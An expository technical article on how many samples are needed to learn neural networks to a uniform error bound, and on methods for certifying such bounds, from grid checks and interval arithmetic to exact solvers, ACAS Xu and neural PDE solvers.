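Knowing that the target is a neural network with a few thousand weights narrows it down much more than a Lipschitz constant does. Even so, Berner and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of input variables.

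They first build a bump from a small network. Choose a centre y and a number M. For each coordinate i, let Λᵢ(x) be zero when xᵢ is below yᵢ − 1/M, and 1 − M|xᵢ − yᵢ| otherwise. Two ReLU units are enough to compute each Λᵢ. The bump is

b(x) = max(0, Λ₁(x) + … + Λ_d(x) − (d − 1)).

No Λᵢ exceeds 1, so b(x) is positive only if all of them are positive, meaning x is within 1/M of y in every coordinate. At y, b is 1. If every weight can be as large as c and every hidden layer has 3d units, each extra layer can multiply the bump's height by up to 3dc. The limit on the weights also limits the slope, so a bump half as wide can be only half as high.

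The next step is to place more than m such bumps without overlap. Each of the m samples falls inside at most one bump, so at least one bump contains no sample.

The target could be zero everywhere, a bump that all m samples miss, or the negative of that bump. The learner receives m zeros in all three cases and returns the same model, so its error is at least the bump's height for one of these targets. To fit m bumps into the d-dimensional cube, their width has to shrink as m^(−1/d), and their height shrinks at the same rate. The number of samples needed for a tolerance ε therefore grows as ε^(−d).

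The same argument works if the learner is adaptive, meaning that it chooses each input after receiving the earlier values. Suppose we run it on the zero function and record the m inputs it chooses. Some bump is zero at all of them. If the target is that bump, the first value is still zero, so the learner chooses the same second input, receives zero again, and continues as before.

A randomised learner might hit the bump by luck, so Berner and colleagues use at least 2m possible bumps for m samples. Any m inputs then miss at least half of the bumps. If we pick the bump and its sign at random, the learner's average error is at least half the bump's height, whatever random choices the learner makes. Its expected error must therefore be at least that large on at least one of these targets.

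More computing power doesn't help, because the information is missing from the samples. Measuring the target's derivatives at the samples doesn't help either, since these are also zero. But the argument depends on measuring the target at single points. The integral of the target over a region, for example, would reveal a lone bump anywhere in that region.

### How large the bound is

For networks with L layers of at most 3d units and weights of at most c in absolute value, the result of Berner and colleagues is

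m ≥ ( c^L (3d)^(L−1) / (1536 d ε) )^d.

One example uses ε = 1/1024, d = 15 inputs, c = 2 and L = 7 layers. Such a network has only about 11,000 weights, but the bound is about 10¹⁶⁰ samples, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

They also prove an upper bound. The learner samples the target on a regular grid and uses the value at the nearest grid point, and

m ≤ ( d c^L (3d)^(L−1) / ε )^d

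samples are enough. This method uses only the Lipschitz constant that the limits on the weights imply. The two bounds depend on ε, c and L in the same way, so knowing the architecture cannot improve the exponent of ε. But they differ by a factor of 1536d² inside the brackets, which becomes about 10⁸³ in the example. Berner and colleagues suspect that neither bound is optimal.

The bounds depend heavily on the limit on the weights. If every weight can be as large as 2, the seven-layer network can have a slope of up to about 4 × 10¹², so ε = 1/1024 is a very fine tolerance for this class. A stricter limit, requiring the squares of the weights in each layer to add up to at most 4, keeps the slope below 128. The table gives the bounds under both limits for d = 15 and L = 7.

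| Limit in each layer | ε | Samples necessary | Samples sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each weight at most 2 | 1/1024 | 10¹⁶⁰ | 10²⁴³ |
| Each weight at most 2 | 0.01 | 10¹⁴⁵ | 10²²⁸ |
| Squares add up to at most 4 | 1/1024 | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10⁸⁵ |
| Squares add up to at most 4 | 0.01 | 5 | 3 × 10⁷⁰ |

In the first three rows, the lower bound alone rules out learning from samples, so the gap doesn't matter in practice. In the last row, the theorems leave open whether the task is easy or impossible. Berner and colleagues note that the exponential growth appears only at very small ε when the weights are strictly limited.

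### Why a small average error takes fewer samples

Learning the same networks to a small L2 error takes a number of samples only polynomial in d. Berner and colleagues cite a standard result that, for function classes with bounded outputs, a mean squared error of ε takes on the order of D/ε² samples, where the pseudodimension D measures how flexibly a class can fit data. For ReLU networks, D grows only polynomially with the number of weights and layers. The result assumes that the learner can find the best-fitting network, which is NP-hard in general.

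A missed bump adds little to the average error because it occupies only about 1/m of the cube. For the L1 error, the bump argument gives a lower bound that falls as m^(−1−1/d), compared with m^(−1/d) for the uniform error. A network of limited size can produce only a limited number of bumps, whereas a target constrained only by a Lipschitz constant can have one in every gap between the samples, which makes even its average error hard to control. The difference between average and uniform error is therefore much larger for networks.

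### Experiments with student and teacher networks

Berner and colleagues also tested how well ordinary training does. In each run, a "teacher" network served as the target, and a "student" network learned from its values at random inputs. The teachers had five layers, up to 32 units per layer, and random weights between −0.5 and 0.5. The experiments combined:

- one or three inputs
- 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples
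- 40 teachers
- students with 32, 512 or 2,048 units per layer
- three batch sizes and three random seeds

That makes 8,640 training runs. For each training method, they averaged the error over seeds and found the teacher with the largest average error. They then reported the method for which this largest error was smallest.

The uniform error was clearly larger than the L1 and L2 errors at every sample size. With one input, the uniform error seemed to level off as the number of samples grew. In the run that determined the uniform error for 100 samples, the L1 error was 0.00024, the L2 error 0.00039 and the uniform error 0.0027. The student missed the teacher's narrow spikes between the samples.

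In Adcock and Dexter's experiments, the spikes were in the trained network. Here they were in the target, as in the proof, even though nobody had put them there. But an error of 0.0027 would meet many tolerances, and these experiments used at most three inputs, so they don't test the exponential growth in d.

### Targets that networks approximate well

This difficulty can also arise when the target is not exactly a network. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) considers targets that networks approximate quickly. For every n, some network with at most n nonzero weights is within n^(−α) of the target at every input, so when α is large, small networks can approximate the target closely.

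The networks may have up to ℓ layers, where ℓ is at least 3, and their weights may grow in proportion to n^θ. Grohs and Voigtlaender prove that the best uniform error anyone can guarantee from m samples then falls essentially as m^(−β), with

β = (1/d) × α / (θℓ + ⌊ℓ/2⌋ + α),

where ⌊ℓ/2⌋ is ℓ/2 rounded down. However large α is, β stays below 1/d, so the number of samples grows at least as fast as ε^(−d). If the number of layers has no limit, β is zero.

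With ten inputs, α = 2, three layers and weights of bounded size, β is 1/15. Making ε ten times smaller then requires about 3 times as many weights and about 10¹⁵ times as many samples. The results also hold for randomised learners and for learners that use common methods to keep weights small.

Polynomials need far fewer samples than networks. Suppose that for every n some polynomial of degree n is within a constant times n^(−α) of the target. Such a polynomial has on the order of n^d coefficients, where d is the number of inputs, and a learner can achieve the same accuracy from on the order of n^d samples. Networks also need far fewer samples when the error is measured in L2. When α is large, slightly more than order ε^(−2) samples are enough, whatever the number of inputs.

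Grohs and Voigtlaender conclude that their results rule out deep learning where high uniform accuracy is required, at least when all we know about the target function is that neural networks approximate it well. If we know something more specific about the target, a manageable number of samples can be enough.

### Targets that need few samples

If the target is a polynomial in one variable of degree at most n, n + 1 exact samples determine it. For example, three samples are enough to recover x² at every input if we already know the degree is at most 2.

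When the samples have small errors or the target is only close to a polynomial, accuracy depends on where the samples are placed. Fitting a degree-20 polynomial through 21 evenly spaced samples can multiply sample errors by about 11,000. With 21 Chebyshev points, which are denser near the ends of the interval, the factor is about 3. *Optimal sampling rates for approximating analytic functions from pointwise samples* (2016) cites the classical result that keeping the errors under control with evenly spaced samples requires about as many samples as the square of the degree.

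This extends beyond polynomials to weighted sums of any n fixed, bounded functions, on any input space. Let V be the set of all such sums. *Sampling projections in the uniform norm* (2024) shows that a least-squares fit to at most 2n well-chosen samples has a uniform error at most a constant times √n times the smallest possible in V. *Randomized least-squares with minimal oversampling and interpolation in general spaces* (2023) gives an explicit factor, which is about 35 for n = 100 and 198 samples. In that case, if some member of V is within 0.001 of the target at every input, the fit is within 0.035.

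The bump argument fails for V because, with well-chosen samples, the zero function is the only member of V that is zero at every sample. Networks of a given size do not form such a set, because they include bumps at every position and no finite list of fixed functions can produce all of those bumps.

Pozharska and Ullrich (2021), in *A note on sampling recovery of multivariate functions in the uniform norm*, allow infinitely many basis functions, as long as later ones contribute less. Their targets belong to a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. In the case they study, a typical target is

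f = c₁σ₁η₁ + c₂σ₂η₂ + c₃σ₃η₃ + …, with c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + … ≤ 1,

where the functions η_k and the decreasing weights σ_k are fixed. They compare samples with more general linear measurements, such as the exact coefficients c_k. Their main condition rules out spiky basis functions: at every input, the first k squares η₁² + … + η_k² must add up to at most a constant times k. If so, n samples do worse than a fixed fraction of n linear measurements by at most a factor of order √(log n).

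One bound covers periodic functions that are smooth in all variables jointly. With eight inputs and smoothness 8 in each, it guarantees a uniform error of 0.05 from about 460,000 random samples for every target whose norm in that space is at most 1, with a failure probability below one in 100,000. If we knew only that the target had a Lipschitz constant of 1, we would need 100 million samples.

However, Dong and Ma (2023) report in *Toward L∞ Recovery of Nonlinear Functions* that for several common kernels, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of input variables. They avoid this growth by assuming that the target function is random.

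In this setting, the inputs lie on the surface of a sphere in d dimensions, and the target is drawn from a Gaussian random field, a probability distribution over functions. The target is a sum of spherical harmonics, which are the counterparts of waves on the sphere. A harmonic of high degree can have a tall, narrow spike, but a random one almost never does. In ten dimensions, the peak of a degree-20 harmonic can be about 2,300 times its root-mean-square value, but for a random one the ratio is below 124 with 99% probability.

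The learner fits a polynomial of limited degree by least squares. If the harmonics weaken quickly enough as the degree rises, the number of samples it needs is polynomial in d and 1/ε, even with noisy data. Without the randomness, a target whose harmonics weaken at the same rate can require exponentially many samples. The theorem is meant for high dimensions, and for one of the decay rates it covers, d must be at least 322.

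### Tanh networks and exact samples

Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*, prove a result that at first seems to contradict the lower bounds for ReLU networks. They replace the ReLU with the smooth function tanh, which rises from −1 to 1. For a fixed architecture with P weights, they show that almost any 2P + 1 sample points satisfy

largest difference at the samples ≥ δ × largest difference anywhere

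for any two networks in a suitable set. The constant δ is positive and depends on the set and the sample points. The set has to be compact and contain only regular networks, in which every hidden unit has some nonzero incoming and outgoing weights and no two units in a layer are copies of each other up to sign.

If the seven-layer network in the ReLU example used tanh instead, 2P + 1 would be about 22,000, compared with 10¹⁶⁰ for ReLU. Both results can hold because a ReLU bump is exactly zero away from its centre, while a tanh bump has a tail that reaches every sample. If the samples are exact, even a tiny tail distinguishes the bump from its negative.

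An example shows how small δ can be. The network

b(x) = ½ tanh(2000(x − y + 0.01)) − ½ tanh(2000(x − y − 0.01))

is a bump of height 1 centred at y. It has two hidden units and seven weights, so the theorem calls for 15 samples. However we place 15 samples between 0 and 1, some y is at least 1/30 from all of them. The bump is then at most about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹ at every sample. The bump and its negative differ by 2 at y but by no more than 6 × 10⁻⁴¹ at the samples, so δ is at most 3 × 10⁻⁴¹ for any set that contains both of them for every y.

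If the samples have errors of up to η and the model fits them exactly, the theorem guarantees a uniform error of at most η/δ. With η = 10⁻¹⁶, roughly the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, this bound is about 3 × 10²⁴. Grohs and Trödler stress that 1/δ can be large and that reaching a small error may still take many samples. In earlier work, they proved lower bounds for tanh networks with rounded samples. For example, the worst-case L2 error stays above a multiple of m^(−1/2) until the number of samples, m, passes a threshold that can grow exponentially with depth.

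The theorem also assumes that the learner can find a network that fits the samples. Grohs and Trödler prove that two standard methods succeed if they start close enough to the right weights, but they do not prove that the methods succeed from an arbitrary start.

### Noisy samples

Noise increases the number of samples needed, even for well-behaved targets. Suppose the target has Lipschitz constant 1 on the interval from 0 to 1, and each measurement has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. Without noise, ten samples are enough to guarantee ε = 0.05. With noise, we can divide the interval into 20 equal cells, measure repeatedly at the centre of each, and use the average as the estimate throughout the cell. The target varies by at most 0.025 from the centre of a cell to its edge, so each average must be within 0.025 of the true value at the centre to keep the total error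 within 0.05.

For a single cell, 62 measurements bring the estimate within epsilon of the true value with 95% probability. Getting all 20 cells within epsilon at once with the same probability takes about 147 measurements per cell, or 2,940 in total.

Charles Stone determined the best possible rates in 1982. For targets of smoothness s with d inputs and n noisy samples, the smallest guaranteed errors fall as

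L2 error: n^(−s/(2s+d))

uniform error: (log n / n)^(s/(2s+d)).

Requiring accuracy at every input adds only a logarithmic factor to the number of samples. The factor arises because the estimate has to be accurate in every cell at once. Reaching a uniform error of ε takes on the order of ε^(−2−d/s) noisy samples, up to that logarithmic factor, compared with ε^(−d/s) exact samples. Both exponents contain d/s, so a high dimension d requires many samples unless the target's smoothness s is correspondingly high.

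### Does it matter that these are worst cases?

Real targets may be nothing like the worst function in a class, which is an objection to these lower bounds on samples as well as to those on model size. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that they analyze the worst case and leave open whether such failures are typical.

The objection is reasonable if the question is how often a learner fails. Spikes are rare in Dong and Ma's random fields, and they caused only small errors in the student–teacher runs. A learner may often return a model within ε of the true function at every input.

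Samples alone can't prove that the learned function is within epsilon of the true function at every input, even for ordinary targets. Suppose f is a ReLU network with at least two hidden layers, and we add to it a bump network that is zero at every sample. The sum is a somewhat wider network that agrees with f at every sample but differs from it inside the bump. If the target class includes these wider networks, the samples aren't enough to determine whether the target is f or f plus the bump, so they can't confirm that a learner that returns f is right, even when it is.

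We can replace the worst case over targets with a probability, as Dong and Ma do. If the target comes from a distribution we assume, the model is then guaranteed to be within ε everywhere with, say, 99% probability. For a particular target, such as a control law or a division circuit, we have to justify that distribution, and we can't use the samples to rule out that the target is one of the exceptions.

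It helps to know something about the target from a source other than the samples, such as the physics behind it or the way someone designed it. For example, Berner and colleagues note that if we know polynomials approximate the target well, we can fit a polynomial to the samples and then write it as a network. They point out that this is very different from ordinary deep learning, because the polynomial fixes most of the network's weights in advance.

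## Fitting and proving a bound when the target can be evaluated

When the target is a slow computation that someone wants to replace with a faster one, they can run it at any input and usually have its formula or program. Running it helps them find a model with a small maximum error, but doesn't by itself prove a bound, because any finite number of runs can miss a narrow region where the error is large. The proof also has to use the formula, a Lipschitz constant, or the fact that there are only finitely many inputs.

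### Minimising the largest error

Bemporad trains a model to minimise the largest error at the sampled inputs instead of the mean squared error. The maximum of several errors has kinks, which slow down the best gradient-based methods, so he replaces it with a smooth function. For errors e₁, …, e_N at N samples, this is

S = (1/γ) log( e^(γe₁) + e^(−γe₁) + … + e^(γe_N) + e^(−γe_N) ).

When γ is large, the largest error dominates the sum. S is at least the largest error and exceeds it by at most log(2N)/γ.

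The value of γ has to suit the size of the errors. On 101 evenly spaced samples of x² between 0 and 1, the two lines from the earlier example rank differently depending on γ. With γ = 100, S is 0.178 for x − 1/6 and 0.155 for x − 1/8, so the line with the smaller maximum error, x − 1/8, scores better. With γ = 10, S is 0.559 for x − 1/6 and 0.565 for x − 1/8, so x − 1/6 scores better. When γ is small compared with 1/error, S ranks models much as the mean squared error does. Bemporad uses γ = 10 unless he states otherwise, so anyone who applies the method to small errors should raise γ or rescale the outputs.

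A small error at the samples is not enough, so he chooses new samples as he goes:

1. Evaluate the target at some initial inputs.
2. Fit the model by minimising S, plus a small penalty on large weights.
3. Search the whole input space X for the input where the model's error is largest.
4. If that error is at most ε, stop. Otherwise add the input to the samples and return to step 2.

Suppose we want to approximate x² with a line on [0, 1] and start with samples at 0 and 1/2. The line x/2 fits both exactly. Its largest error is 1/2, at x = 1, so we add that input. The best line for the three samples is x − 1/8, which is also the best line for the whole interval. The Remez algorithm works in a similar way for polynomials, but Bemporad's method works with any model that has adjustable parameters. As a result, the fit in step 2 may not be the best possible. The largest error can also rise from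 one round to the next, so the method keeps the best model from all the rounds.

One of his examples is a pendulum with friction and a spring that stiffens as it turns. The target takes the current angle, angular velocity and torque, and returns the angle and angular velocity a tenth of a second later. For each output, he fits a network with ten ReLU units and a linear term, starting from 100 samples and adding 50. On a laptop, this took 152.1 seconds for the angle and 176.3 for the angular velocity.

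The worst errors he found were 0.081 radians and 2.64 radians per second, which he reports as maximum relative errors of 2.82% and 5.67%. The second percentage looks small because it corresponds to a scale of about 47 radians per second; the pendulum can speed up a lot in a tenth of a second. The input angular velocities range only from −5 to 5, so an error of 2.64 is more than a quarter of that range.

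In another example, he approximates a control law with a worst error of 0.0646, compared with 0.3989 for a model trained on the squared error.

Sometimes only the sign of the target matters. Suppose f(x) ≤ 0 means x is safe, and we want a simpler test g(x) ≤ 0 that never accepts an unsafe input. Bemporad fits g to the sign of f, then searches the unsafe inputs for the lowest value of g and subtracts slightly less than that value from g everywhere. The shifted g is positive at every unsafe input, though it may reject some safe ones. He uses this to find a convex polygon inside a nonconvex set, which takes 52.6 seconds.

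### When a search is not a proof

The largest error found by the search in step 3 is always a lower bound on the uniform error, because the model is off by that amount at the input the search found. It is also an upper bound only if no other input has a larger error.

Bemporad searches with DIRECT ("dividing rectangles"), an algorithm that divides X into boxes, evaluates the error at their centres, and keeps splitting the boxes that look most promising or are still large. He proves that the bound is valid after enough search steps, but doesn't say how many. In his experiments, each search stops after at most 2,000 evaluations.

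If 2,000 evaluations are spread evenly over a three-dimensional unit cube, every input is within about 0.04 of an evaluated point in the max-norm. If the Lipschitz constants of the target and model add up to 10, the largest error could exceed the largest one found by about 0.4. DIRECT concentrates its points where the error looks large, so the gaps elsewhere are wider.

The search is therefore good at finding failures, but it doesn't prove the bound if we stop it early. Bemporad acknowledges that the guarantee depends on the global optimiser and that the method suits small problems. The fitted models are still just as useful. A certificate concerns only the finished model, so we can fit it with any method and prove the bound afterwards with a different one.

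### Checking every input

If X is finite and small enough, we can compare the model with the target at every input. A single-precision number has 32 bits, so a function of one such number has at most 2³² inputs, or about 4.3 billion. Checking them all takes about seven minutes at ten million comparisons a second. A function of two single-precision numbers, or of one double-precision number, has up to 2⁶⁴ inputs, and the same check would take about 58,000 years.

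Developers of mathematical libraries use this method for functions such as the exponential and the logarithm. A computer cannot return the exact value of e^x, so the strictest standard is correct rounding, which means returning the floating-point number closest to it. In single precision, correct rounding keeps the relative error below about 6 × 10⁻⁸, except for results too small to have full precision.

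Correct rounding differs from a fixed tolerance because the error it allows depends on the exact value. Suppose we round to whole numbers and the exact value is 2.49. The correct result is 2, and any approximation between 1.5 and 2.5 rounds to it. The approximation can therefore be too low by 0.99 but too high by only 0.01.

Jay Lim and Santosh Nagarakatte's RLIBM project at Rutgers University looks for polynomials whose values round to the correct result at every input. For each input, they use a high-precision library to compute the correctly rounded result, then find the interval of real numbers that round to it. They next look for a polynomial whose values lie inside these intervals at a sample of inputs. Because a polynomial's value is linear in its coefficients, standard linear programming software can solve this quickly. They then test the polynomial at every input, add any inputs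 where it fails to the sample, and solve again. In 2021, they extended the method to 32-bit numbers by dividing the inputs into ranges, each with its own polynomial. Their library gives the correct result for all 2³² inputs.

This is the same loop as Bemporad's, except that it checks every input instead of using a search that may stop too early. The check also runs the finished code, so it covers all rounding errors.

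The CORE-MATH project provides correctly rounded versions of the standard C functions in single precision, some up to three times as fast as those in the widely used GNU library. For functions of one variable, its developers can test every input. The power function x^y takes two inputs, so they have to rely on a mathematical analysis of the algorithm's error instead.

### A grid with Lipschitz constants

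On a continuous input space, we can evaluate the error on a grid and add (K_f + K_g) r to the largest value to account for inputs between grid points, as in the earlier bound from samples. If we have a formula for the target, we can often prove a value for K_f, rather than assume one, by bounding the target's derivatives.

Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, bound the model's Lipschitz constant by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of its layers, as Berner and colleagues do. For each layer, they use the norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The resulting bound is 1.84 for the five-unit network that approximates x², close to the network's steepest slope of 1.8. For the three-unit spike, the bound is about 8,500, though the steepest slope is 2,000. The overestimate can grow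 by a further factor with each additional layer.

Wittig and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training whenever the computed bound on the network's slope exceeds the known bound on the target's slope. If the training data form a fine enough grid and the total loss is small enough, the network is within the tolerance of the target at every input. Their theorem assumes that some network in the class can approximate the target while keeping its computed bound low, not just its actual slope.

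Suppose that K_f + K_g = 10 on the unit cube, with distances in the max-norm, and that the proven bound may exceed the largest error on the grid by at most 0.01. Then we need 10r ≤ 0.01, so r can be at most 0.001. Neighbouring grid points can therefore be 0.002 apart, which requires 500 points per axis.

| Inputs | Grid points | Time at a million points per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | less than a millisecond |
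| 2 | 250,000 | a quarter of a second |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10⁸ | 2 minutes |
| 4 | 6.25 × 10¹⁰ | 17 hours |
| 6 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 500 years |

The same Lipschitz constant applies everywhere, so a single steep region requires a finer grid over the whole space. Allowing more slack reduces the number of points, but only by a fixed factor. With six inputs, ten times as much slack reduces the number by a factor of a million, to about 1.6 × 10¹⁰.

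### Bounds for a whole box at once

We can bound the error over a box of inputs instead of evaluating it at points. Interval arithmetic does this by replacing each number in a calculation with a range. If x is between 0 and 1, then x² is between 0 and 1 and x − 1/8 is between −1/8 and 7/8. Their difference is therefore between −7/8 and 9/8.

This bound is correct but very loose, because the true error is always within ±1/8. The calculation treats x² and x − 1/8 as if they could vary independently, so it allows for x² being 1 while x is 0. Smaller intervals tighten the bound. To prove that the error stays within 0.15, we need 40 intervals of equal width, or 19 if we choose their widths freely.

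The same loss occurs inside a network. The network max(0, x) + max(0, −x) computes the absolute value of x. For x between −1 and 1, each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2, although the true maximum is 1.

Tools such as CROWN reduce this loss by keeping bounds that are linear functions of the input. If the input t of a ReLU unit lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then

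max(0, t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).

For the two units of the absolute-value network, these upper bounds are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. They add to 1 because the terms in x cancel.

Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, point out that CROWN and its relatives bound the outputs of a fixed network through its known weights. That is a different task from bounding the distance to an unknown function. If the target is known, we can bring it into the same calculation by bounding it with linear functions too. Near a centre c, we have

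x² = c² + 2c(x − c) + (x − c)².

With c = 1/2, the linear part is x − 1/4, and the last term lies between 0 and 1/4 for every x from 0 to 1. Subtracting the model x − 1/8 leaves an error between −1/8 and 1/8, so one interval is enough to prove the exact bound. Ordinary interval arithmetic needed 19 intervals to prove a weaker bound.

### Exact solvers and their cost

If we fix which ReLU units pass their input through and which return zero, the network is a linear function on the inputs that produce this pattern. A linear programming solver can then find the largest output on those inputs. An exact solver covers all the patterns, ruling out many at a time when it can show that no input produces them or that their outputs are too small to matter.

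In the worst case, this takes a very long time. A network with 300 hidden units has 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but deciding whether one exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks with linear conditions on their inputs and outputs. As with finding the best weights, no known algorithm is efficient in every case.

Guy Katz and colleagues gave a proof of this in 2017. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired some flaws in that proof and showed that the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends the one-layer result to every input space that contains a ball, however small. Proving that the output never exceeds a given threshold is coNP-hard on any such space.

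Verifying a network with one hidden layer is manageable when it has few inputs, because n units divide a d-dimensional space into at most about n^d linear regions. Restricting the number of inputs doesn't help with deep networks, since *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification is still NP-complete for networks with only four inputs and four units per layer when depth is unrestricted.

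Certifying a uniform bound can be as hard as verifying a network in general, even when the target is constant. Suppose we want to know whether a network's output ever exceeds t, and interval arithmetic gives a lower bound L on its output, with L below t. If the target is the constant (t + L)/2 and the tolerance is (t − L)/2, the network meets the tolerance at every input exactly when its output never exceeds t.

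These results are for the hardest networks of each size, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. Researchers compare tools on the same benchmarks in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the latest round, in which the organisers again ran all the tools on standard hardware.

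### Certifying closeness to a known system

The competition's usual task is to prove that a network's outputs stay inside a given set. To prove that they stay close to a nonlinear target, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, combine an exact solver with linear bounds on the target. They divide X into boxes and process each box as follows:

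1. Replace the target with its linear approximation at the centre of the box, plus a range that covers the remaining error. If this range is wider than ε, split the box.
2. Ask the solver Marabou 2.0 for an input where the network could be more than ε from any value in the range. If there is none, the box is certified.
3. If the solver finds an input, evaluate the true target there. If the error really exceeds ε, record a counterexample. Otherwise the linear approximation was too coarse, so split the box and try again.

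One approach is to handle each output separately and choose which axis to split by how much each contributes to the error of the linear approximation. Inputs that affect an output only linearly need few splits, which avoids much of the computation a uniform grid would require.

They compare their method with dReal, an earlier solver that works directly with the nonlinear formulas. The networks in the table have three hidden layers of 64 units, and dReal had a one-hour time limit.

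| System | Inputs | Mathiesen and colleagues | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 0.56 s | 459 s |
| Jet engine | 2 | 19.3 s | over 1 hour |
| Steam governor | 3 | 69.5 s | over 1 hour |
| Low-thrust spacecraft | 7 | 94.5 s | over 1 hour |

Larger networks can take far longer. Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network with 4,205,571 parameters on the Lorenz system, a standard three-variable example of chaos, then trained a smaller one with 66,947 parameters to imitate it. Proving that the two networks differ by at most 0.6 everywhere in the chosen region used 3,504,327 boxes and took 89 hours and 13 minutes on a desktop computer with a 2015 processor.

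A proof attempt that fails over the whole input space can still show where the bound holds. In another experiment, a network predicted the next 50 states of a small dynamical system. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, or a root-mean-square error of about 0.045. With ε = 0.1, the method found 29 counterexamples but certified 99.03% of the input space in under three minutes. A user could run the network in the certified boxes, which the average error alone would not have identified, and the original system everywhere else.

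### Replacing collision-avoidance tables

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, chooses among five pieces of advice: no action, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers precomputed a score for each piece of advice in each situation and stored the scores in a table of about two gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft's certified computers.

In 2016, Kyle Julian and colleagues proposed replacing the table with neural networks, which reduced storage by a factor of about 1,000. A later version uses 45 networks, each with five inputs that describe the two aircraft's relative position, headings and speeds, and six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. Together the networks have about 600,000 parameters, which take up 2.4 megabytes in single precision.

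These networks became a standard test for exact solvers. In their 2017 paper on hardness, Katz and colleagues also introduced a solver called Reluplex and used it to check ten properties of the networks. One property is that the score for "no action", where lower is better, stays below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. They proved several properties for the networks they checked and found inputs that violated others.

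None of these proofs shows that the networks stay within ε of the table. They cover particular conditions in particular regions, so a network could satisfy all ten and still score some other input very differently from the table. A computer could compare the networks with the table at every grid point, because two gigabytes of single-precision scores is only about half a billion numbers. The system interpolates between grid points, so a certificate for those inputs would need a method like that of Mathiesen and colleagues, with the interpolated table as the target.

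In 2021, Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid system that uses the networks where they pass verification and keeps parts of the original table as a backup. The backup takes up some of the memory the networks save, but the networks no longer need to be accurate everywhere.

### Neural solvers of differential equations

With a differential equation, we usually can't evaluate the target, because it is the unknown solution. We can still put a candidate solution into the equation and measure how far the two sides are from agreeing. This difference is the residual. For some equations, mathematicians can prove a stability bound:

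uniform error ≤ C × largest residual,

where C is a known constant and the candidate meets the initial and boundary conditions exactly. If it doesn't, the bound has extra terms for those errors.

Take the equation u′ = u with u(0) = 1, whose solution is eˣ. If the residual of a candidate is at most R for every x between 0 and 1, and the candidate starts at 1, then its error is at most (e − 1)R, or about 1.72R. The polynomial

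1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24 + x⁵/120

has a residual of size x⁵/120, which is at most 0.0083 on this interval. This proves that the polynomial is within 0.0143 of eˣ everywhere between 0 and 1, without evaluating eˣ. The true largest error is 0.0016, so the bound is about nine times too large. On an interval of length 10, the constant is e¹⁰ − 1, or about 22,000, and the bound is much less useful.

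*Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons et al., 2026) applies this approach to neural networks. Training makes the residual small at sampled inputs, but it can still be large between them, so the paper uses dReal or auto-LiRPA, a tool based on CROWN, to bound the residual over the whole domain. It then multiplies this bound by the stability constant and compares the result with a reference solution.

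One example is Poisson's equation on a unit square, which describes the shape of a membrane under a steady load. The certified residual is 0.0321, and the certified error on the boundary is 0.000017. For this square, C can be 1/8, because the function x(1 − x)/2 has a constant second derivative of −1 and peaks at 1/8. The error is therefore at most 0.0321/8 + 0.000017, or about 0.0040, while the actual error is 0.0018. The solution never exceeds 0.051 in size, so the proven bound is about 8% of its peak. Certifying the residual took 45 minutes.

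The bounds are much looser for the Van der Pol oscillator, whose stiffness determines how abruptly its motion changes. Its state has two components, and the table gives the larger of their two certified bounds.

| Problem | Certified bound | Reference error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson's equation | 0.0040 | 0.0018 | 2 |
| Van der Pol, stiffness 1 | 0.017 | 0.00031 | 54 |
| Van der Pol, stiffness 5 | 0.23 | 0.0012 | 190 |

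For some equations, Mukherjee and colleagues prove a bound only on the average error. For the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how two phases of a material separate, they use a certified residual to bound the L2 error, but this does not bound the largest error.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate bounds a model's error relative to a written target, which may not be the function people care about. In the pendulum example, the target is a numerical simulation, so the simulation's error must be added to the bound. In the Lorenz example, Mathiesen and colleagues prove that the small network is within 0.6 of the large one. If the large network is itself off by up to 2, the small one could be off by up to 2.6. A collision-avoidance network that matched its table perfectly would also repeat any mistakes in the table. Without a written target, this kind of certificate is impossible.

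The bound also applies only inside the stated input space, which a system can leave while it runs. Suppose we release Bemporad's pendulum from rest at an angle of π radians with no torque, a state inside the input space. With the parameters he gives, the spring accelerates the pendulum at about 3,200 radians per second squared, and its speed passes the limit of 5 radians per second in less than two milliseconds. The certificate can cover the prediction for the first tenth of a second, but it doesn't cover the next prediction if the pendulum is still outside the input space by then. Using such a model repeatedly requires a separate proof that the system stays inside the input space.

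Some certificates also depend on assumed constants. Ataei and colleagues bound the distance between a network and an unknown function using samples and a Lipschitz constant, so the bound grows as an input gets farther from the data. An earlier version of the method had a violation rate of up to 8.2% in their tests. They attribute its sensitivity partly to how it divided the Lipschitz constant among the parts of the network. The new version removed these violations, but its guarantee still holds only if the constant is correct for the true function.

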